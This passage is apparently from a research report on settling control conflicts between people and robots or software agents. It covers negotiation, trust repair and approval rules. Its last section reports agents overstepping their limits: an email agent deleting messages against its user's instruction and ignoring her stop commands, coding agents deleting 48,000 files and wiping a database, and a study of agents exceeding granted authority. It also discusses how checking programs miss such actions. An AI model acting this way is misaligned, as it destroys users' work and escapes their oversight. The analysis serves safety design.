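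When the machine yielded, its goal converged on the person's and the conflict stopped. When the index is close to 1, the gap between the goals shrinks by 2% per step, so it halves in a little under a second and falls by about 90% within three seconds.

These results show that the rule works in a simulation with no real people. The simulated person never changed their mind, and the machine had exact information about their goal. At the hazard sign, the operator had not entered the new goal, so the software would have had nothing to yield to.

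A partly adjusted goal can also be worse than either original goal. If the person's goal is to pass an obstacle on the left and the machine's is to pass it on the right, a goal halfway between them leads straight into the obstacle. Yielding gradually therefore works better for small differences in position than for choices between separate routes.

#### Inferring the goal

A machine can try to infer the goal from the person's commands. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a robot that predicts where the person intends to go and replans its path to match. The researchers tested it in a search-and-rescue task, where a robot that replanned this way might not have tried to drive away from the sign.

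A wrong inference can itself create a conflict. In one trial in *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026), a person using a robot arm to reach for a pill bottle spent nearly 12 seconds trying to move the arm slightly away and change its angle, but the system kept dragging it back to a grasp from above. Goal yielding would not have helped, because the system would have yielded towards the wrongly inferred goal.

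A system that infers a person's goal needs a way to detect when its inference is wrong. If the person keeps pushing away from the inferred goal for several seconds, the system should lower its confidence in that goal and reduce its help.

#### Showing the machine's goal

The person may also be wrong about what the machine is trying to do. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) measured disagreement between people and a robot with no assistance, with ordinary assistance, and with assistance plus a guidance field that conveyed the robot's intent. Ordinary assistance did not noticeably reduce disagreement, and in one scenario it did worse than no assistance. Adding the guidance field reduced disagreement significantly compared with both.

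Ten of the 12 people who stated a preference chose the version that showed the robot's intent. The study is small, but it is a reason not to try to end a conflict by adding more help, because a person who doesn't know what the help is for may resist that too.

### Ranked rules based on attention and intent

Panagopoulos and colleagues gave the search robot's newer switching software, HierEMICS, seven ranked rules. These draw on the operator's attention, the operator's inferred goal and the robot's progress. When the rules point to different decisions, the software follows the higher-ranked one.

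The ranking matters because slow progress can have several causes. A takeover may be useful if the operator has looked away from the screen, but it will probably start a conflict if they are steering steadily towards a new place.

Thirteen people used both versions with a simulated robot.

| Average per trial | Earlier software | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
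| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| All switches of control | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

HierEMICS seems to have removed mainly the disputed switches and kept most of the others. If each conflict consisted of one takeover and one reversal, the 5.15 fewer conflicts would account for about 10.3 of the 11.8 fewer switches.

If each person completed one trial with each system, the collision averages correspond to 16 collisions with the earlier software and 3 with HierEMICS. Panagopoulos and colleagues report *Z* = −2.266 and a *p*-value of 0.23 for this difference, but the two-sided *p*-value for that *Z* is about 0.023. The printed figure is apparently missing a zero, and the difference is statistically significant, whereas a *p*-value of 0.23 would mean it could easily be due to chance.

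The experiment can't separate the effects of attention, intent and the ranking. Nearly five conflicts per trial remained, and some conflicts are likely to persist however much inference improves, because an operator can change their mind faster than the software can recognise a new goal.

### Negotiating over the controls

Another option is to let the person and the software negotiate briefly before control changes hands. Requiring consent for every transfer doesn't settle what happens when they disagree, so Rothfuß, working with the University of Birmingham's Extreme Robotics Lab, made the software give way as time passes.

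#### How the software concedes

Either side can propose a switch between manual and autonomous driving. If the other side disagrees, a four-second negotiation begins, during which either can accept the other's choice. A bar on the screen shows the operator how much time is left.

The software first puts a value on each option. The error, *g*, ranges from 0, when the robot moves as fast as the planner recommends, to 1, when it makes no progress. The current mode is worth 1 − *g*, and the other mode is always worth 0.8. Rothfuß fixed this value for simplicity, because it is hard to predict how well the robot would do in the other mode.

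The software starts by proposing the option with the higher value. As the deadline approaches, it accepts a larger and larger loss. If *d* is the difference in value between the two options, it concedes after:

time to concede = 4 × *d*^*ε* seconds

In the negotiation, the software concedes close to the deadline if the number *ε* is small and early if it is large. The next table uses an *ε* of 1 and assumes that the operator is driving and refuses to concede.

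| Error *g* | Value of manual driving | Value of autonomous driving | Software proposes | Software concedes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Manual | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Autonomous | 1.2 seconds |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Autonomous | 3.2 seconds |

Anyone who copies the method should follow the thesis's description in words, because the sentence after the printed formula reverses the condition, which would make the software concede immediately.

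The difference *d* is at most 0.8, so the software always concedes before the four seconds are over, whatever the value of *ε*. The negotiation gives the software a few seconds to try to persuade the operator, but an operator who keeps refusing always wins.

#### The search-robot experiment

Ten experienced robot operators drove a simulated robot through a search area, once with the earlier switching software and once with negotiation added. They had to leave the planned path to inspect objects around two victims. Rothfuß expected conflicts there because the software had no information about the detours.

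| | Earlier software | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Average disputes per run | 8.7 conflicts | 7.1 negotiations |
| Total collisions | 18 | 8 |
| Collisions during a dispute | 12 | 1 |
| Average completion time | 238.4 seconds | 231.4 seconds |
| Average workload rating, out of 100 | 51.7 | 38.8 |

The operator and the software disagreed almost as often as before, but their disagreements did less harm. Outside the disputes, there were six collisions with the earlier software and seven with negotiation, so the whole improvement in safety came from having fewer collisions during disputes. Rothfuß explains that operators who were fighting for control could not concentrate on avoiding obstacles. The robot's sensors also could not detect some of the boxes, which made an unwanted switch to autonomous driving more dangerous.

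Rothfuß did not test the results for statistical significance because the group was small. The individual figures still give reasonable support for the claim that negotiation reduced collisions. Seven operators had fewer collisions with negotiation, three had the same number and none had more. If negotiation made no difference, all seven changes would go in the same direction about once in 64 times. The evidence that negotiation made operators faster is weak, since six were faster with it, three were slower and one took the same time.

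Eight of the ten operators found the earlier software more intrusive. But at least four wanted control as soon as they asked for it, without negotiating. One warned that an operator with "tunnel vision" might miss a negotiation, which is plausible given how the participants in the low-battery experiment ignored the screen. Another suggested a beep that continues until the operator has chosen.

Operators also complained that they had to tell the robot the same thing several times. Negotiation settles who drives, but the software keeps its old goal and soon has a reason to request control again. Combining negotiation with the kind of inference that HierEMICS uses could reduce these requests. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a more ambitious design in which a learned driving system and a slower set of logical rules about human values both feed into the negotiation, but it doesn't show that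 this combination reduces conflict.

#### Negotiating a route by car

Rothfuß also tested negotiation with 33 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself through a grid of streets, and at each junction the driver and the software had up to nine seconds to agree on a direction. The driver could see the traffic at the next junction. The software had traffic data for the whole grid, but its data for the next junction was sometimes wrong.

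| Design | If they still disagreed after nine seconds |
|---|---|
| Driver leads | The car followed the driver |
| Software leads | The car followed the software |
| Negotiation, with the software conceding as time passed | The car followed the driver |
| War of attrition, in which each side weighs the cost of holding out | The car followed the software |

In the last two designs, the software could change its choice during the nine seconds if its preference was weak. Both produced significantly shorter journeys than the designs in which one side simply led. Participants also found them more satisfying, reliable and intuitive, though less transparent than having the driver lead.

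Journey times did not differ significantly between the last two designs, although they gave the final decision to opposite sides. In this task, who made the final decision seems to have mattered less than the software's ability to give way when it had little to lose. But Rothfuß deliberately gave each side information that the other lacked, which made cooperation more useful. The worst result of a bad decision was a traffic delay, so the study also provides little guidance on who should make the final decision when a mistake could kill someone.

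### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on how long the operation can wait and on who is mistaken.

| Remedy | Time available | What it requires | If the person is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked rules | Less than a second | Reliable readings of attention and intent | Works only if a rule about the danger ranks above the person's wishes |
| Goal yielding | A few seconds | The person's actual goal | The machine adopts the mistake |
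| Negotiation | About 4 to 10 seconds | A person who notices the request and can answer | The person can win by holding out, unless the machine has the last word |
| Short lockout | A few seconds | An action that ends before the lockout does | The mistake lasts longer |
| Explaining the machine's reason | Several seconds or more | A person who can take in the message | Helps if they lacked information |
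| Entering a new goal | Half a minute or more | A person with time to use the map | The machine pursues the wrong goal |

A four-second negotiation can't prevent a crash that is two seconds away, so the system has to apply a rule its designers chose beforehand, such as letting either side stop the robot. Goal yielding can also work within seconds, but only for small corrections when both sides already roughly agree on what to do.

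When a disagreement could last minutes, as during a long inspection, the operator should give the machine the new goal or tell it not to interrupt. Otherwise, the two may have to repeat even a successful negotiation every few seconds. The software can ask for the new goal after the first reversal, when there is good evidence that its goal may be out of date.

Conflicts are hardest to settle when the person's judgement is the problem. In the low-battery experiment, both goal yielding and the search robot's form of negotiation would have kept the robot at the target while its battery ran down. Replacing the camera picture with a short message worked much better, because most people had only lacked information that the software could supply.

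Two people understood the message and still kept control. Further explanation might have persuaded them, but that isn't reliable enough when the loss would be severe. In such cases, the system needs a rule that lets the machine keep control against the person's wishes, with a trigger as narrow as the one for ground collision avoidance. If there are minutes to spare, a second person could decide instead. Either way, the machine has overruled the operator, who may trust it less the next time.

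## Restoring trust after an unwanted takeover

A machine that overrules its operator may end one conflict but make another more likely. Suppose the search robot has driven away from the hazard sign and the operator has taken back control. In the next corridor, the operator watches the robot for mistakes, takes over the first time it pauses, and drives slowly while checking the route. The software treats slow progress as poor driving, so it takes control again, and the operator trusts the robot even less.

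### How one takeover leads to the next

Researchers have measured parts of this cycle separately, and the rest is inference.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Conflict over control lowers trust | Measured in an experiment |
| People with less trust watch more closely | Measured, but only as a correlation |
| People with less trust choose manual control more often | Estimated with a model of their choices |
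| People with less trust interrupt a manoeuvre earlier | Inferred |
| The machine treats the result as poor performance | Built into some software, such as the search robot's |
| The machine then takes over again sooner | Inferred |

The evidence for the first link comes from the simulated smart home. Comments from drivers in the experiment by George and colleagues suggest a reason for the link. When the steering force opposed what they meant to do, some felt that the car was taking control instead of sharing it.

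*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people with less trust looked at the central mirror sooner while a simulated car drove itself. This doesn't prove that a takeover would make a given person check more.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had 16 people each handle 60 simulated hospital deliveries, either letting a robot drive itself or driving it manually. In the model that best explained their choices, people with high trust let the robot drive itself 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the difficulty, and people with low trust did so 46% to 51% of the time. The model infers trust partly from these same choices, so the link between trust and choice is partly built in. People also chose before each delivery began, so the experiment can't show whether distrust makes people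 interrupt a robot sooner.

### The Delft search-and-rescue study

If an operator distrusts a machine because it overstepped its authority, the machine could give up some of that authority. Kroon (2025) tested this in *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, with 30 people from the author's social network. Each led a simulated rescue team with two robots for up to 30 minutes. RescueBot explored by itself, while HelperBot did the jobs the participant chose. After about four minutes, RescueBot sent HelperBot on a job without asking the participant.

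RescueBot then promised all participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also lowered its autonomy. It now recommended clearing an obstacle instead of announcing that it would, and let the participant decide. These participants also got a button that stopped RescueBot from calling on HelperBot.

Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire three times. The scores are apparently out of 100.

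| Average trust | Promise only | Promise and less authority |
|---|---|---|
| Before the unapproved action | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| Just after it | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| End of the mission | 58.8 | 55.1 |
| Change after the attempted repair | −1.4 | −5.9 |

Trust fell significantly over the mission and did not recover in either group. The difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.15). Compared with a promise alone, the effect of reducing authority has a rough 95% range from 13 points worse to 4 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

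The unapproved action was also a weak test of trust repair. It served the mission, and trust had dropped by only about two points in the group that later got the button, so there was little to repair. One participant even reported making all the decisions that the robots acted on. The simulation then slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and several people complained about slow robots. The slowdown could explain some of the later decline in trust. Trust can also fall steadily when problems keep occurring, as it did in the 22 simulated drone teams that McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*.

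Kroon suggests that the button reminded people of the violation and gave them more to do. The reminder is plausible, but the evidence on workload is mixed. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and among people who had the button, those who reported a higher workload lost less trust or regained more.

Nine of the 15 people with the button used it, and five of those nine ended the mission with RescueBot allowed to call on HelperBot again. Those five seem to have wanted temporary control over the robots. A designer could offer that even if it doesn't raise trust scores.

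### Comparing the remedies

Most research on trust repair concerns what a robot says after a mistake. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants in total. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

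In the delivery experiment, the robots failed a quarter of the time and then gave one of four kinds of message. The table compares the model's estimates of how trust changed after each event.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 21% |
| Robot fails and gives a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot fails and gives a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
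| Robot fails, apologises and promises to improve | 67% | 4% |
| Robot fails and denies responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Person drives the robot | 14% | 0% |

A successful delivery restored trust twice as often as the best message did. The long explanations also said that staff had fixed the fault or were fixing it, so their effect may have come from news of the repair. Participants can have seen only about 240 failures in the 960 deliveries, so the differences between messages are uncertain.

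These figures also show the value of getting people to try the robot again. Someone with low trust who sends it on half of the easy deliveries has about an 8% chance per delivery of regaining high trust. A long explanation after every failure raises this to 9%. If the person sent the robot every time, the chance would be 18%. Operators are slow to return to automation they can't see working, so an easy, low-risk task may restore more trust than a better explanation.

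#### Apologies and explanations

An apology can improve how people feel about a robot without convincing them that the robot will work. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found this when a robot apologised after a scripted failure, and recommends combining apologies with corrective action. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies, and that denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation.

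Acknowledging a failure helps even when the robot can't identify what went wrong. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that froze, misplaced pieces or failed to grip them. People rated it higher when it said something might have gone wrong than when it carried on as if nothing had happened.

An unwanted takeover is usually a decision by the software, and a decision is harder to explain than a fault. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on simulated military missions with a human or robot guide who led them close to an explosion. The guide then said the cause was either a weak sensor or a deliberate choice to take the quickest route. Students rated the guide out of 5 just after the explosion and again after the explanation.

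| Rating | Explained as an error | Explained as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4, then 3.0 | 2.4, then 2.8 |
| Benevolence (acting in the student's interest) | 3.1, then 3.8 | 3.2, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, then 3.8 | 3.1, then 3.2 |

Explaining the choice made the guide, whether human or robot, seem more capable but less concerned for the student. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery in trust may have come from continuing safely rather than from the explanation.

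A deliberate choice can still be acceptable if the reason is good. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people fight simulated fires with a robot that once refused to come when called. Half saw only "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. It returned after 30 seconds in both cases.

| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
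|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't prevent the initial drop, but people who received it regained almost all the lost trust, while the other group regained about half. This is encouraging for a robot that has to overrule someone in an emergency. However, on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell almost equally in both groups, by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. The curt "I'm busy" may also have been worse than silence.

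In one experiment, the firefighting robot left the participant to help someone in danger, whereas in the other, the military guide endangered the participant to save time. It would be dishonest for designers to present every takeover as an error, even though people forgive errors more easily. The operator would also wait for a repair to a machine that had worked as designed.

#### Promises and reduced authority

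A promise is risky if the cause of the takeover remains. *Robot Broken Promise?* found that a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. A promise from the search robot's software to stop interrupting would be misleading while the software still had the old goal.

Giving way can increase trust, but people may take advantage of it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compared three robot behaviours in repeated encounters where one side had to yield. People gave a median trust rating of 5 to the robot that yielded predictably and 2 to the one that always tried to make them yield. But they increasingly exploited the first robot's yielding to get ahead. A third version, which adapted its behaviour to prevent this, received a rating of 3.

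Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which a robot that corrected its own mistakes without asking restored trust better than one that waited for permission. This finding may not apply after an unwanted takeover, because the person was already objecting that the system had acted without permission.

### Enough trust for the next task

Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that teams should aim for enough trust to do the task at hand, which they call "satisficing trust". How much is enough depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building requires little trust, while an unreliable drone near civilians requires more than people are likely to give it.

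A team can therefore close the gap by repairing trust or by giving the person more control, so that the task requires less trust. It can also deliberately reduce trust, for example by warning that the next job may be too hard for the robot. Full repair may take longer than the mission allows, and it could leave people trusting the robot too much.

How much trust is enough could depend on the object being handled, as with the robot arm that cleared a table. Someone who put its chances of success at 70% would trust it enough for the can, which required 67%, but not for the wine glass, which required 75%. Their trust would not need to rise before the robot took the can.

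This is a sensible goal, but Webb and Hunt have not tested their framework as a whole. Most tasks have no score from which to calculate a threshold. Webb and Hunt propose that the robot estimate people's trust from signs such as manual overrides, delegated tasks and physical distance. An override can also mean that the robot has the wrong goal, and the robot would then try to repair trust when it needed new instructions. Even so, treating an override as possible distrust would be better than treating it as bad driving, which keeps the search robot's cycle going.

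A person who takes more control needs less trust in the machine, but they also have more work and see less of what it can do, so their trust may stay low. Low trust could be enough for a routine search but too little for a sudden emergency, when nobody has time to rebuild it. Webb and Hunt partly address this by recommending that teams agree before the mission on when the level of autonomy will change, and review those changes afterwards.

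### When distrust is correct

Distrust is correct when the machine is likely to do worse than the person at the task, or when its rule for taking over is wrong. Kox and colleagues describe a loss of trust after a malfunction as a functional response. Persuading the operator to ignore that distrust would remove a safeguard.

The delivery experiment is a good example, although Mangalindan and colleagues don't present it as one. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and driving by hand always earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match manual driving. Driving took more effort, but on points alone the distrustful participants were right to prefer it, and a message that restored their trust in the robot would have lowered their scores.

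Denial kept trust highest in that experiment, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it unless the robot was not at fault. A remedy should therefore be judged by whether it leads people to rely on the machine more where it performs well, and only there, rather than just by whether it raises trust ratings.

Too little suspicion is also dangerous. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who worked with an AI coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed hidden defects while feeling confident. An operator who watches the system closely after a bad takeover may therefore be responding appropriately.

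### Changing the person, the machine or the authority

The cause of the takeover should determine the remedy.

| What the investigation found | What to change | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does the task well, but the person expects it to fail or misreads its signals | The person's training | They leave it in control where it does well and still step in where it does badly |
| The machine had the wrong goal, lacked information or performed poorly | The machine | The same situation no longer triggers a bad takeover in tests |
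| Each side is sometimes right, but they can't settle which in time | The authority of each side | Disputes end quickly without overloading the person |

Training is the wrong choice if it only teaches people to tolerate a bad takeover. It works best when people can see a record of good decisions. Such a record also seems to have helped fighter pilots come to trust automatic ground collision avoidance. Changing authority is often the fastest option and can protect people while engineers repair the machine, but it doesn't fix a wrong goal or a faulty sensor.

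The Delft study shows why the diagnosis matters. Some participants complained that the robots had gone silent, and one felt that control "could be taken from me at any time". Judging from the logs, people had probably missed a robot's question or answered it with the wrong command, so the robot was still waiting for a reply. Fixing this required clearer questions and a way for the robots to repeat them, which neither an apology nor less autonomy would have provided.

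### Resuming joint work

The following order puts safety and diagnosis before any attempt to raise trust. No experiment has tested it as a complete procedure.

1. Put one side in control and block further takeovers for the same reason. Keep any narrow emergency protection that still works.
2. Have the machine report what it did, which goal it was pursuing and what triggered the takeover. It should apologise if it was wrong, but promise nothing that its designers or operators have not changed.
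3. Let the person correct the goal or supply missing information, and check that the machine has accepted the change.
4. Decide whether the machine is fit for the next task. If it isn't, leave that function off.
5. Agree who may take over and when, then restart with an easy task that the person can watch and stop.
6. Return further authority only after the machine has met a standard set beforehand, such as ten corridors without a needless takeover.
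7. After the mission, compare the log with the person's account, and correct any rule that counted a justified override as poor performance.

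## Setting approval and interruption rules for software agents

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that can use tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A person and an agent can both act on the same files or inbox, so they can conflict much as the operator and the search robot did. But a software agent rarely takes control from its user. More often it continues past the point where the user wanted it to stop, and the user may find out only afterwards.

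### How people and agents share control

A vehicle moves continuously, so whoever takes over can usually start correcting a bad course at once. An agent works in separate steps, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An edit to a file with saved earlier versions is easy to undo, but an email to a customer is not. Interrupting the agent after a step that is hard to undo prevents the next one but doesn't reverse the damage. People therefore have to exercise much of their control in advance, by limiting what the agent can do or approving its steps.

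Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers several ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a step goes ahead | When the person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The person | Before each step that needs permission |
| Plan approval | The person, for the approach as a whole | Before the work begins |
| Auto mode | A separate checking program | When the agent asks, or by interrupting |
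| Bypassed permissions | The agent | Only by interrupting |

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent in auto mode can read and search files freely, and can edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those changes later. A program checks most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the folder. A vague request doesn't count as consent, so if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), the program should block the agent from deleting branches on a shared server.

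After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the person. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026.

An interruption ends the agent's turn, and the user then decides what happens next. As long as the interruption works, the user and the agent are unlikely to keep overriding each other, as happened with the search robot.

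### How often people approve and interrupt

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). In that paper, a "turn" starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts.

| Claude Code users | Newer | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without any manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
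| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the person was often still at the screen. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people watch a screen for that long.

By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

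Most permission requests concern harmless commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's checking program blocked 89% of the same commands.

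The testers' own files were not at risk, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode. Still, the decline during sessions fits the usual account of approval fatigue, and users evidently read some requests, since they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans give them more to consider than shell commands do, because the commands look much alike after dozens of them.

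Automatic checking makes mistakes too. Anthropic found that its checking program missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the program had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where mistakes could damage important infrastructure.

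Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies build on its models. People appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. An AI model made these judgements and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share may be lower than 73%.

### Distrust or competent supervision

Experienced users let the agent run without approval more often and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic suggests that newer users check each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If growing distrust explained the interruptions, we would expect experienced users to go back to approving steps by hand.

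The reasons for interrupting mostly fit this explanation. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user wanted to take the next step themselves, for instance to test the result. The operator at the hazard sign also needed to supply context, which requires no distrust of the agent's general ability.

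Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop would be expected if people interrupt in response to problems.

The evidence for competent supervision has gaps, however. The study did not measure trust. It compared accounts of different ages, so people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. Those who stayed may also have taken on harder tasks that needed more correction. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", but the difference is larger over a whole session than in a single turn. If turns are independent, a 5% per-turn interruption rate gives a 19% chance of at least one interruption in a four-turn session, and a 9% rate gives 31%.

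Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined users' skill in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

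This suggests that good supervisors delegate more and also recover better when things go wrong. But the model rated expertise partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. Users who corrected the agent well were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so part of the link between expertise and recovery comes from how expertise was measured.

For the average user, competent supervision explains frequent interruptions better than distrust does, but that explanation may be wrong for a particular user. What the person does after interrupting is more informative than how often they interrupt. Someone who adds a missing fact and lets the agent continue is still relying on it, while someone who finishes the job by hand and turns off automatic approval, even for work the agent does well, probably distrusts it. Rare interruptions are just as ambiguous,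 because the person may trust the agent or may have left the room.

### When an agent doesn't stop

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent had gained her trust by managing a smaller test inbox well for weeks.

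The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. All these accounts rely on Yue's own posts.

Yue said that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's working memory. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, so weeks of successful use had not tested whether the instruction would survive compaction. The approval rule existed only in the conversation, and once it was lost, the email account's permissions did not prevent the deletions.

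The stop command also failed, apparently because it depended on the agent to obey it. As far as the reports show, only Yue could end the process, and only from one computer. When she later asked about the instruction, the agent said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply doesn't establish what went wrong, because a language model can produce such a confession whether or not the instruction was in its working memory when it acted.

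Yue and the agent came into conflict because a safeguard had disappeared and her authority to stop the agent didn't work in practice. Distrust played no evident part in starting the conflict, since Yue had trusted the agent and nothing suggests that it rated her judgement as poor.

Even a working stop button can be too slow to prevent damage. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September incident in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. The agent misread where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another. At that speed, a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700 files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the deletion as an allegation. *An AI Agent Wiped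 a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April another coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

When an agent works quickly, people need a way to recover what it destroys. In November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that he got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

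SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon researchers that put agents through thousands of test runs. The agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of them. This figure does not measure how often agents do so in everyday use or how often they cause harm.

### When to act, ask, wait or hand back

A software agent has to choose when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, even though people reply late and some actions may already be under way. Researchers studied these decisions long before language models, as Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in their November review, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. Mirsky and colleagues propose, but did not test, applying the older decision rules to modern agents, adjusted for whether a step is reversible, what the agent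 has permission to do and whether the person is available. They also warn that asking doesn't help if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to answer.

#### Lessons from a meeting scheduler

One source of approval and interruption rules is a system that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports that each user's software assistant could postpone a meeting, decide for the user, or ask whether they would attend.

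An early version of the assistant waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then let the assistant decide by itself after five minutes without an answer. One assistant did so and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

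Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with strategies planned in advance. For example, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. The choice of strategy depends on how good each side's decision is likely to be, how soon the person will probably answer, how much harm the delay would do, and whether the agent can gain time, for example by postponing the meeting once.

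The agent should stop waiting and decide for itself when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the person's better judgement. If each extra minute does the same harm and a reply remains equally likely, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when delay becomes more harmful or a reply becomes less likely over time.

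Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The planning software then had to find a strategy that avoided those actions, which is the kind of enforcement Yue's instruction needed.

#### The cost of asking

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* compares the expected value of doing nothing, asking the user and acting. Horvitz applied this method to LookOut, a program that offered to create calendar entries from emails, but the method works equally well for deletions.

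Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its user wants to delete 200 emails permanently. We can measure the costs in minutes of the user's time:

- Answering a question costs 1 minute.
- Replacing wrongly deleted emails costs 600 minutes.
- Deleting unwanted emails by hand, if the agent leaves them, costs 5 minutes.
- Restoring emails that the agent wrongly moved to a recoverable trash folder costs 3 minutes.

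In this invented example, the user never refuses a deletion they want.

| Agent's choice | Calculation | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 0.05 × 600 | 30 |
| Ask a user who catches every mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes | 1 + 0.05 × 0.864 × 600 | 26.9 |
| Leave the emails alone | 0.95 × 5 | 4.75 |
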